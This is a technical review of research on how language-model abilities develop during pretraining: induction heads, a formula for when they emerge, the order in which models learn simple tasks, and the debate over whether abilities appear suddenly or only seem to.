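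For large models, the argument relies more on their resemblance to small ones. The measurements followed the same course at every size, and some induction heads in the 13-billion-weight model did more than copy. One attended to the matching word in a sentence's translation. Another was tested on lines like "purple frog: 2", where the number stood for a pair of categories, in this case a color and an animal. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same pair. These examples were hand-picked, so they show what such heads can do, but not how much of the model's in-context learning they account for.

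Olsson and colleagues called the evidence for large models correlational because they had not removed heads from any of them. They also had only about 15 checkpoints per model, each with twice as many training updates as the one before. Other mechanisms that combine heads across layers might form at the same time, and large models have more heads that could form them. Feed-forward layers can also interact with the heads, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. The steady gap of 0.4 nats is ambiguous too. Predictions at token 50 keep improving, so maintaining the gap is harder later in training and may take additional mechanisms.

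### Two meanings of in-context learning

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attribute few-shot learning to a different set of heads, called function-vector heads. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model has to solve another. Each function-vector head outputs a vector that represents the task, such as "give the opposite".

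The two claims concern different abilities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Given "hot, cold; tall, short; wet", a model should answer "dry", which literal copying can't produce because the word isn't in the prompt. The gap between tokens 50 and 500 is an average over ordinary text, which contains many repeated names and phrases that a copying head can predict.

The gap is also a poor guide to few-shot ability. Olsson and colleagues found that it was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion weights. The larger model predicted every token better, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. The gap is therefore weak evidence about which heads let the larger model learn a task from examples. Induction heads probably explain most of the sudden early improvement in the use of long contexts, but the 2022 experiments did not establish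 whether they also explain few-shot learning in large models.

### A formula for when the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings are enough to predict when induction heads appear. These are the batch size $B$, counted in sequences, and the context size $C$, the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of training tokens at emergence is

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

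Each update covers $BC$ tokens, so the number of updates is

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Doubling the batch size therefore makes the heads appear after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Neither count alone is a reliable measure of training progress, which may partly explain why the n-gram stages described earlier didn't line up across models by tokens or by updates. Nobody has shown that the same formula holds for those stages.

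Aoyama and colleagues dated emergence by fitting three straight segments to each model's best prefix-matching score over training and taking the first bend, where the score starts to climb. They did this for 29 models they trained themselves, with 50 to 350 million weights, and six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, partly because $B$ and $C$ help determine both counts. In a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

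Model size made no difference. When the researchers added it to the formula, its exponent was −0.003, with a standard error of 0.063. However, every model above 350 million weights was a Pythia model with the same batch and context size, so the evidence for larger models comes from a single training set-up.

Pythia has $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$, which gives

$$N = 574{,}000 \times 1{,}024^{0.63} \times 2{,}048^{0.38} \approx 574{,}000 \times 78.8 \times 18.1 \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens}$$

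or about 390 updates. The estimate shifts somewhat with the fit. Using the average exponents from a smaller set of runs with three random seeds, the date would be about 330 updates.

An earlier study, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025), put the change in Pythia at about 2 billion tokens. The formula gives the start of the rise, while Aoyama and Wilcox took the first checkpoint where the score exceeded a threshold. Pythia has checkpoints at updates 256, 512 and 1,000 (0.5, 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens). A score that began rising around update 390 and crossed the threshold between 512 and 1,000 would fit both results. This consistency is not independent evidence for the formula, because the data behind it included the Pythia models.

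Anthropic's small models are a better test, and the formula is less accurate for them. They had a context of 8,192 tokens and about 128 sequences per batch, so the formula predicts that the heads would appear after about 0.37 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw the change at 1 to 3 billion. Some of the gap probably comes from different ways of dating the change. The slow rise in the models' learning rate, which took 1.5 billion tokens to reach its peak, may also have contributed, though Pythia's took even longer.

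The more likely problem is the long context, which is four times the longest in the data used for the formula. Aoyama and colleagues also suspected that very long contexts could be a problem, because in some of their other runs the heads seemed to form later as the context grew very long. A longer context supplies more text per update and more repetition, but it also puts more tokens between A and its earlier occurrence and adds more wrong places to attend to. They suggest that the benefits level off and the added difficulty then outweighs them, in which case the formula would apply only to moderate context sizes.

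### Repetition in the training text

Copying is worth learning only if text repeats itself in a predictable way. Aoyama and colleagues describe this with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine words are repeats, so frequency is 0.33. Of those three, only the last "the" is followed by a word that followed it before, so reliability is also 0.33.

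The researchers generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages, set the two quantities to chosen values, and trained 60 small models on the results. Heads formed above a boundary that follows roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Strong heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped, even though 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. This is probably because, at a reliability of 0.1, a head that copied the token that followed last time would be wrong nine times out of ten.

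Other properties of the text mattered mainly near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when a few words were very common and most were rare, as in real language, and words fell into groups whose members behaved alike.

The boundary doesn't apply directly to real text. In the web pages that Aoyama and colleagues used, stretches of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07, well below the boundary, yet models trained on such stretches formed induction heads. One difference is that every word in the artificial text had the same repetition rate. In a real article, a surname may follow a first name every time, while the word after "the" keeps changing, so a low average can include many cases where copying predicts the next word correctly.

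Experiments on real text did confirm that repetition matters. No heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain hardly any repeated pairs. When the researchers kept the context at 64 tokens and varied only the share of passages with a repeated pair, more repetition made the score climb faster but had no clear effect on when the climb began.

### Markov chains and the delay before copying

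Real text mixes so many patterns that it is hard to see what a model does before its induction heads form. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) used a much simpler task. Each training sequence came from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The chains had two or three symbols, and each sequence had its own randomly chosen transition probabilities, so a model had to estimate them from the sequence itself and couldn't succeed by memorising them.

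The best estimate comes from counting. If symbol $i$ has been followed by something $N_i$ times so far, and by symbol $j$ on $c_{ij}$ of those occasions, then with $k$ symbols in all

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

If a sequence has three possible symbols, and 2 has followed 1 in five of seven cases, the probability that 2 follows the next 1 is 6/10. A two-layer transformer learned to make nearly optimal predictions. Its first layer attended to the previous symbol, and its second layer attended to every symbol that had followed an earlier copy of the current one. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head, because it combines all the earlier cases instead of copying one.

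The model reached this solution in stages. It first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted the symbols that were common in the sequence, and after a long plateau switched quickly to counting pairs. One-layer models never made this last switch. The order resembles the n-gram stages of early pretraining, but in those stages a model learns statistics of the whole training set and stores them in its weights, while this model took its counts from the prompt.

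The middle stage seems to have delayed the models in learning to count pairs. When the researchers trained models on chains in which all symbols are equally common in the long run, which makes counting single symbols useless, the models learned to count pairs much sooner. This was true even when they were tested on the original kind of chain.

A simplified two-layer model suggests why the plateau occurs. At the start of training, the gradient pushes the second layer towards matching identical symbols but barely pushes the first layer towards looking back one place. That push comes only once the second layer is partly right. The simplified model also predicts a temporary preference for looking back an odd number of places, which Edelman and colleagues found in the real transformers too. This supports the explanation, although a task with three symbols leaves out most of what a language model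 has to learn.

### A worse match to human reading times

People take longer to read words that are harder to predict, so researchers can use a language model's surprisal to estimate reading times. They measure the fit by how much adding surprisal to a statistical model that already includes other properties of the words improves its predictions. The fit improves early in pretraining and later levels off or declines, even as the language model's loss keeps falling. Oh and Schuler (2023) found that the fit peaked at around 2 billion tokens in all the Pythia models.

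Aoyama and Wilcox showed that the 2 billion figure is specific to Pythia. They trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes, which changed when specialised attention heads formed, in some cases to as early as 64 million tokens. The peak in fit also shifted, and it coincided with the formation of these heads in three of four collections of reading times. The exception, MECO, has known errors.

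The evidence that copying causes the decline is weak, although the explanation is plausible. An induction head can retrieve the exact wording of a phrase from hundreds of tokens back, which few readers remember, so some words are far more predictable to the model than to people. But switching off heads one at a time gave inconsistent results, and no correlation between a head's copying score and its effect on the fit remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The decline also began at about the same point in one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, as in two-layer models.

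Aoyama and Wilcox also trained two-layer models with a penalty on copying, which nearly eliminated it. At the end of training, the fit was better than normal for some collections and worse for others. A penalty on syntactic attention improved the fit more consistently, but it still declined in many of the models. They suggest that memorisation later in training may explain part of the remaining decline.

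## The order in which ten models learned simple tasks

Copying from context appears early in pretraining, and Liu, Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether other abilities also have a regular place in the sequence. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* they propose the implicit curriculum hypothesis. Schools teach skills in a deliberate order, while pretraining text arrives in random order, yet they argue that models still learn from it in a predictable sequence. The hypothesis has three parts:

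1. Different models learn tasks in much the same order, even if their training data differ.
2. A model learns a combined task after it has learned the parts.
3. Tasks that a model represents in similar ways internally have similar learning curves.

### Tasks and models

Liu, Sun and colleagues put together 91 tasks. The 53 simple ones include copying a random string, changing "b" to "B", turning "run" into "running", translating "hello" into French and naming a country's capital. Some, such as picking the right definition of "mumble", come from a set of psychological tests published in 1976. The other 38 tasks are composites, which apply two or more operations to the same word. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires using the "-ing" form and capitalizing it, and turning "hello" into "ruojnob" requires translating it into French and reversing the letters.

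The ten models have between 410 million and 13 billion weights. They are three sizes of Ai2's OLMo 2, a 7-billion-weight model from its successor, OLMo 3, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and four sizes of Pythia. The study covers the first trillion tokens of each model's training, except for Pythia, whose shorter runs it covers in full. A task counts as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model answers at least 80% of the questions correctly.

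### How similar the orders are

To compare two models, Liu, Sun and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence point in each and calculated the Spearman rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between task $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ tasks with no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The 45 pairs of models had correlations from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. For 91 tasks without ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that a task's ranks in two models typically differ by about 16 places. The models therefore learned largely the same tasks early, in the middle and late, but the exact order varied much more.

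| Position | Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Copying and simple pronouns | "gTpigTHK" → "gTpigTHK" |
| Second | Changing case | "b" → "B" |
| Third | Word forms | "child" → "children" |
| Fourth | Tasks that need knowledge, such as translation | "hello" → "bonjour" |
| Last | Harder tasks, including many composites and multistep reasoning | "Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4" → 28 |

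Size seems to affect the order at least as much as training data does. OLMo 2 1B's order correlated more strongly with that of Pythia 1.4B (0.92), a model of similar size from another developer, than with that of OLMo 2 13B (0.72). The lowest correlation, 0.64, was between the smallest model and the largest. These results are good evidence that the order isn't peculiar to one dataset, but weaker evidence that it would hold for a very different one, because all ten models are transformers that learned mainly from English text and code.

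### Parts before combinations

In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite emerged after both of its parts, as predicted. It emerged before one part in 19 comparisons (weak inversions) and before both in 3 (strong inversions). If the order were random, the composite would come last in only a third of comparisons and first in another third, so the tendency is not due to chance.

This order doesn't show that a model needs the parts to learn the composite. If a model forms plurals correctly 85% of the time and capitalises correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 77% of the time. Both parts have passed the 80% mark and the composite has not, even though the model has nothing more to learn about combining them. The 54 successes also include ties, because Liu, Sun and colleagues count a composite as in order if it emerges no earlier than its parts. Ties are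 probably common, since the checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart.

All three strong inversions involve giving the first letter of a word or sentence. In the published examples, the simple task uses a sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks start from a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN" → "a". In that respect, the composite tasks may have been easier than their supposed component.

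More generally, a model may not divide a task into parts the way a person would. People add long numbers, or multiply them by a single digit, from the right, because each column may carry into the next. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained on addition learned the leftmost digit first and then worked towards the right. When they learned to multiply a long number by a single digit, they learned the leftmost digits and the units digit in parallel, then progressed inwards from the left.

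### Predicting learning curves from function vectors

The third part of the hypothesis relies on function vectors, each of which represents a task inside the model. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted these vectors from prompts with solved examples and found that adding one to the model's internal state can make it do the task on a prompt with no examples. They also had some success adding the vectors for two tasks to get the model to do a more complex one.

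A related method takes the vector from the whole residual stream instead of from selected heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the name "task vector" only for this version. Liu, Sun and colleagues tried both kinds on nine of their models and used the residual-stream vector for eight, so their result mostly doesn't depend on identifying the right heads.

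They then hid the learning curve of one composite task and tried to reconstruct it from the curves of the other tasks. The method, kernel ridge regression, estimates the accuracy at checkpoint $t$ as

$$\hat y(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i(t)\, k(v, v_i)$$

Here $v$ is the hidden task's vector, $v_i$ is the vector of another task, and $k$ is a measure of similarity that is large when the two vectors are close. The coefficients $\alpha_i(t)$ come from fitting the known curves, with a penalty on large values. Tasks with vectors closer to $v$ therefore have more influence on the predicted curve.

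Liu, Sun and colleagues did this for 26 composites in each model. The average $R^2$, a measure of fit that is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.68 to 0.84. The average error in predicted accuracy ranged from 7 percentage points in OLMo 2 7B to 20 in Pythia 410M. One of the best predictions in OLMo 2 7B was for translating French into English capitals ("bonjour" → "HELLO"), with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and an error of under 2 points. The prediction for translating English into French capitals ("hello" → "BONJOUR") was much worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.51 and an error of about 7 points, because the tasks with the most similar vectors had rather different learning curves.

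When the predictions could be based only on simple tasks, their average error rose in all nine models, by a mean of 13.5 points. Liu, Sun and colleagues call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that the learning curves of composite tasks have something in common that the curves of their parts lack. For example, knowing when a model learned to translate and when it learned to capitalise is not enough to predict how well it does both together.

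The $R^2$ figures need some care here. In OLMo 2 13B, restricting the basis to simple tasks raised the error from 10 points to 24, yet $R^2$ went up slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. The usual $R^2$, the share of variance explained, can't do this. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, and an average error of 0.242 limits $R^2$ to

$$1 - \frac{0.242^2}{0.25} \approx 0.77$$

The reported figure is probably a squared correlation, which is high whenever the predicted curve has the right shape, even if its values are much too high or too low. The error in percentage points is the safer measure of accuracy.

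The test is also easier than forecasting a new ability. Many of the composite tasks are similar, so when the researchers left out "hello" → "BONJOUR", the basis still included "hello" → "HOLA". Leaving out every translation task would have been a harder test. The researchers also built the vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the method can't predict when a model will learn a skill it doesn't have yet. It estimates a missing learning curve from others measured over the same stretch of training. That could still save a developer some testing, and it is evidence that similar internal representations go with similar learning curves.

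### Fixed and relative pass marks

The agreement between models depends heavily on the definition of emergence. Liu, Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with several definitions on nine models (36 pairs), leaving out Pythia 2.8B.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
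| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Four-fifths of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

For OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 1.4B, the correlation is 0.72 when a task counts as learned at a score of 50%, but falls to 0.09, no better than chance, when the threshold is half of each model's best score. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the relative threshold, which can give a weak model an early date for a task it never really learns. They suggest that a fixed threshold comes closer to showing when the computation behind a skill starts to work.

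This is a fair criticism of relative thresholds, but with fixed ones, the measured order depends on difficulty as well as timing. If a model starts to improve on two tasks at the same moment and ends at 98% on one and 82% on the other, it will pass 80% on the first task well before the second. If models pass a fixed threshold in the same order, that could therefore mean only that the same tasks are easy for every model.

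Tasks that a model never learns may also add to the agreement. The supplementary comparisons use a somewhat larger set of tasks, including about 100 for Pythia 410M. A model that small probably reached 80% on far fewer, so the rankings presumably put unlearned tasks at the end. Two models that fail the same tasks would then seem to learn in a more similar order than they do. A relative threshold removes this source of agreement because it gives a learning date to every task with a score above zero.

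Some of the dates are also noisy because some tasks have few questions. One reading task has only 5, basic arithmetic has 10, and three logic tasks have 12 each. On 12 true-or-false questions, a model that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 10 or more right, and it gets another chance at every checkpoint. Requiring three passes in a row rules out most lucky guesses, and the mean correlation remained at 0.79 with that rule, so lucky guesses can't explain much of the result.

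The experiments support a common order in which models become competent at these tasks. They provide much less evidence about whether models begin to learn them in a common order. Most of the tasks are also only a word or a sentence long, and nobody has shown that longer work such as programming follows a similar sequence.

### Earlier studies of language and mathematics

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found a similar order in *Probing Across Time*, using a relative measure. They retrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-weight successor to BERT, and tested about 62 checkpoints. On one set of grammar tests, 97% of the improvement came in the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model needed more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. On many of the reasoning tests, it showed no stable learning.

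Models trained on Wikipedia, news or stories alone still learned grammar before facts, though the choice of text had a large effect on how they learned facts. A model trained only on stories learned facts very slowly. Because these broad categories keep their order under a relative measure, fixed pass marks can't fully explain the shared order. But relative measures can fail too. In the same study, RoBERTa got its best score on a test with questions such as whether a chicken always or never has horns from its random starting weights, so by a relative definition it had learned the task before training began.

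*From Next-Token to Mathematics* (Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, 2024) compared models with a school curriculum. It used 44 skills, from kindergarten to eighth grade, from the Common Core, the mathematics standards that most US states use. A program generated new problems for each skill, since a model may have seen the answers to an old benchmark during training. GPT-4 put the problems into words and then, as a check, translated each one back into symbols. The researchers discarded any problem whose answer had changed.

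Early in training, OLMo 2 7B, Amber and Pythia 12B were more accurate on problems from earlier grades than on those from later grades, and this generally remained true. All three are among the ten models that Liu, Sun and colleagues used, so this extends the finding to new tasks but not to new models. Again, the pattern could reflect difficulty as much as order.

The models often learned individual skills in a different order from the curriculum. They learned sixth-grade exponents very quickly, probably because there are few small powers and they are easy to memorise. They also learned decimals early, but learned fractions late or not at all. Mishra and colleagues suggest this is because 0.28 + 0.45 looks a lot like 28 + 45, whereas adding fractions requires first finding a common denominator. Pythia did better at sums of up to four two-digit numbers than at word problems with easier sums,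 so its score on the word problems partly reflects how well it understood the English.

### Why the order might be shared

Several explanations would fit these results, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews the main ones. In a theory by Michaud and colleagues (2023), models learn skills in order of how often they help to predict text. Capital letters matter on every page, French translation on relatively few, and French translation in capitals on fewer still. Models would therefore learn the parts before the combinations even if the parts did not help them learn the combinations. These frequencies are also fairly similar across large collections of text, which would explain why models from different developers learn skills in a similar order.

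In other theories, one skill depends on another. Learning one skill may make it possible to learn a second, or broad training may supply what a narrow skill requires. Mishra and colleagues lean towards this kind of theory, suggesting that models learn easier mathematics first because harder skills build on it in the text people write.

Checkpoints from finished runs can't show whether models learn the parts of a composite task first because the parts are more frequent or because the composite depends on them, since the parts are nearly always more frequent. A better experiment would train two models on equal amounts of a composite task and remove most examples of one of its parts from the second model's data. If the second model learned the composite just as early, frequency would be the better explanation. If it learned the composite much later, the part was probably a prerequisite.

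## Whether skills appear suddenly

Many skills seem to appear suddenly on a chart of accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether the model really changes that quickly or the test only makes it look that way. The dispute began with comparisons between models of different sizes and has since moved to changes within a single training run.

### Abilities that seem to depend on size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion weights, when their scores jumped. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion weights, but Google's PaLM beat chance with 540 billion. If abilities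 appear this suddenly, researchers can't use tests on small models to predict what larger ones will be able to do, including anything dangerous.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blame the scoring. Suppose an answer is $L$ tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent. The chance of a perfect answer is then

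$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

For a five-token answer, steady improvement on each token looks like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The last column falls in a straight line, while accuracy stays low and then rises sharply. Small tests make the rise look more sudden, because a model with a true accuracy of 3% has about an even chance of scoring zero on 20 questions.

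Multiple-choice tests distort measurements of progress in another way. If a question has two options and a model's probability for the right one rises from 45% to 55%, its mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth improvement, and with enough test questions even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, relied on exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps in multiple-choice scores disappeared when they used the Brier score instead.

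Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores hadn't improved. They thought scoring was an incomplete explanation because multiple-choice scores jumped too, but the LaMDA result largely answers that objection. Their other point still stands: they couldn't predict from the steady improvement in the loss at what model size accuracy would rise sharply, which anyone who needs the whole sum to be right still needs to know.

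Some tasks also require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a certain number of layers, however the task is scored. This threshold doesn't show whether a model with enough layers learns the task suddenly.

### Jumps in the probability of one token

A smooth average can hide sudden changes if they happen at different times for different questions. Baherwani and colleagues therefore tracked individual prompts through their Pythia runs, recording the probability the model gave to the correct next token. One prompt gave a string twice, leaving off the last token the second time. Others required the model to continue a numbered list, or to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

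The probability typically stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of this rise varied widely between random seeds, even for models of the same size and design. Some of the smallest models never succeeded on the repeated string, while all ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average.

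This measure has no pass mark, so the original objection doesn't apply directly. But probability can still exaggerate a steady change. If the correct token's score rises steadily from 5 points below the only likely alternative to 5 points above it, its probability goes from 0.7% to 99.3%, and most of that increase happens during the middle two-fifths of the score's rise. A jump between two checkpoints could also have taken 2 billion tokens of training. The curves show that learning is fast compared with the whole run, but they don't show that it is instantaneous.

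Accuracy jumped at different times for different prompts of the same task, so accuracy over a large test would rise more gradually. Some broader measures, however, change abruptly, such as the use of long contexts when induction heads form. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

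### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

The attention-patching experiment gives better evidence that something specific changes inside the model. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, one head at a time. Each patched head took only its attention weights from the later checkpoint, so the information it passed on still came from the earlier one.

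They ranked the heads by how much replacing each one raised the probability of the correct token, then replaced up to 16 at once. This recovered most of the jump, which replacing any single head did not. For the repeated string, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy, much like the two heads in an induction circuit. In the example with Mary and John, one head shifted most of its attention from "John" to "Mary".

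The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right information once its heads attended to it. The test is lenient, though, because directing attention to the right token in a copying task supplies much of the answer, and the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. The result is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck on these prompts, but weaker evidence that the earlier model had learned everything else the skill requires.

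Baherwani and colleagues also built a task with a known correct attention pattern. The model sees 16 random bits, $x$, and must produce 16 more:

$$y = Ax \bmod 2$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ selects three input bits. The row's output is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, the bits 1, 0 and 1 give an output of 0. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict the output, because the third is equally likely to flip it or leave it unchanged. Finding part of the pattern therefore barely improves a model's predictions.

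The loss stayed flat for long stretches and fell in steps. Each step came when the model learned one row. In the case the researchers examined closely, two heads narrowed their attention to the relevant bits at the same moment. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores for the correct positions, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned the task almost at once. This is a cleaner test than patching because the model still had to learn the rest of the calculation.

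The difficulty grew quickly with input length. With 8 bits, models could learn every pattern the researchers tried. With 32, they almost always failed within 10,000 updates unless each output depended on just one bit or on all of them. More attention heads helped, perhaps because each head searches for a pattern separately. This might also explain why larger Pythia models learn sooner. However, the correct positions in this task never change, whereas an induction head has to find a new match in every text.

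### Success and failure by random seed

Most studies of model size use only one model per size, so their results can't show whether a skill appeared because the model reached a threshold size or because that training run was lucky. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that did badly.

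Variation between training runs can make scores jump even when the chance of success rises only gradually. Suppose a failed run scores 0 and a successful one scores 80, and the chance of success rises from 40% at one model size to 60% at the next. The average score then rises from 32 to 48. But a researcher who trains only one model at each size has a 36% chance of seeing a jump from 0 to 80, and a 16% chance of seeing a fall from 80 to 0.

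There was also a real threshold, at a smaller model size than the one where most runs began to succeed. One-layer models of any width were perfect on sums of the length they had trained on but never managed the longer ones. Once models had enough layers and heads, a group of successful runs appeared abruptly, and its share of all runs then grew gradually with model size. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

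To test larger models without training each one from scratch, they took a trained Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on news mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around that level or better. At 10%, the loss on MMLU answers also split into two groups, while the loss on the training text did not.

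A score of zero here means the model gave no valid answer, so chance mostly determined whether it relearned the format, not whether it knew the material. All 80 runs also inherited nearly all their weights from the same trained model. The Pythia seeds are better evidence about pretraining. They also suggest that some runs that look like failures may just be late, since the same skill can appear at very different points in different runs.

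Training runs can split over grammar in the same way. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on artificial English in which every example of turning a statement into a question fitted two rules, one that moves the main auxiliary verb and one that moves the first auxiliary. For "The dog that can swim will bark", moving the main auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and moving the first gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Most six-layer models trained from different random seeds followed the correct rule every time, but some followed the wrong one every time. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, apparently without settling on either rule.

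### Jumps hidden in a smooth loss

Searching for sudden changes one skill at a time only finds skills that someone thought to test. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, instead split up the loss itself, first by token and then by direction of movement in the weights. If $b$ is one such direction, its contribution to the change in loss on token $x$ is approximately

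$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is how steeply the loss changes along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$ between checkpoints. The full method adds a correction for curvature. The researchers chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply, added up the contributions over training, and grouped tokens whose running totals followed similar curves.

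They tried the new method on a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 348 + 271, the tens add up to 11, so the model must carry 1 into the hundreds. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. In the group with the highest share of carries, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% under the new method. About 36% of the new method's groups changed suddenly after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

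Comparing the purest groups slightly favors the new method, because it regroups the tokens for every direction and so has more chances to find a pure group. But one of its first two directions already gave a group that was 90% carries, so the extra chances can't fully explain the result.

In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, some groups of tokens matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Their loss changed sharply along one direction, but changes along other directions smoothed out the total. This makes a hidden breakthrough harder to interpret, because the model's predictions for those tokens did not suddenly improve.

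### How many jumps could add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a theory that reconciles sudden skills with smooth loss. They suppose that a model learns separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that it either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful far more often than others. If the $k$-th most common one matters for a share $p_k$ of predictions, then

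$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. Once the model has learned the first $n$, the loss it could still remove comes from all the rarer ones:

$$L_n-L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \text{constant}\times n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss after learning everything. If learning a quantum takes a number of updates proportional to $1/p_k$, then $n$ grows as $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ after $S$ updates, and the remaining loss falls as $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the number of updates adds 64% to the number of quanta learned but removes only 18% of the remaining loss, because the new quanta are rarer. The model learns each quantum suddenly, but there are so many that the total loss falls smoothly.

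Michaud and colleagues showed that a network can learn individual skills suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly. They trained a network on 500 artificial tasks, each of which was to work out whether three particular bits contained an odd number of 1s. Some tasks were much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, and the drops came roughly in order of frequency, most common first.

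The theory fits real text less neatly. When the researchers compared Pythia models of different sizes, predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes rather than one. The theory can explain this if most predictions use several quanta, but that assumption makes the theory hard to disprove. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation and that, with one run per size, some of the sharp improvements could be noise. Baherwani and colleagues later tested one of the skills Michaud's team had identified, continuing a numbered list, and found that it improved suddenly during training. This supports the theory only for that skill.

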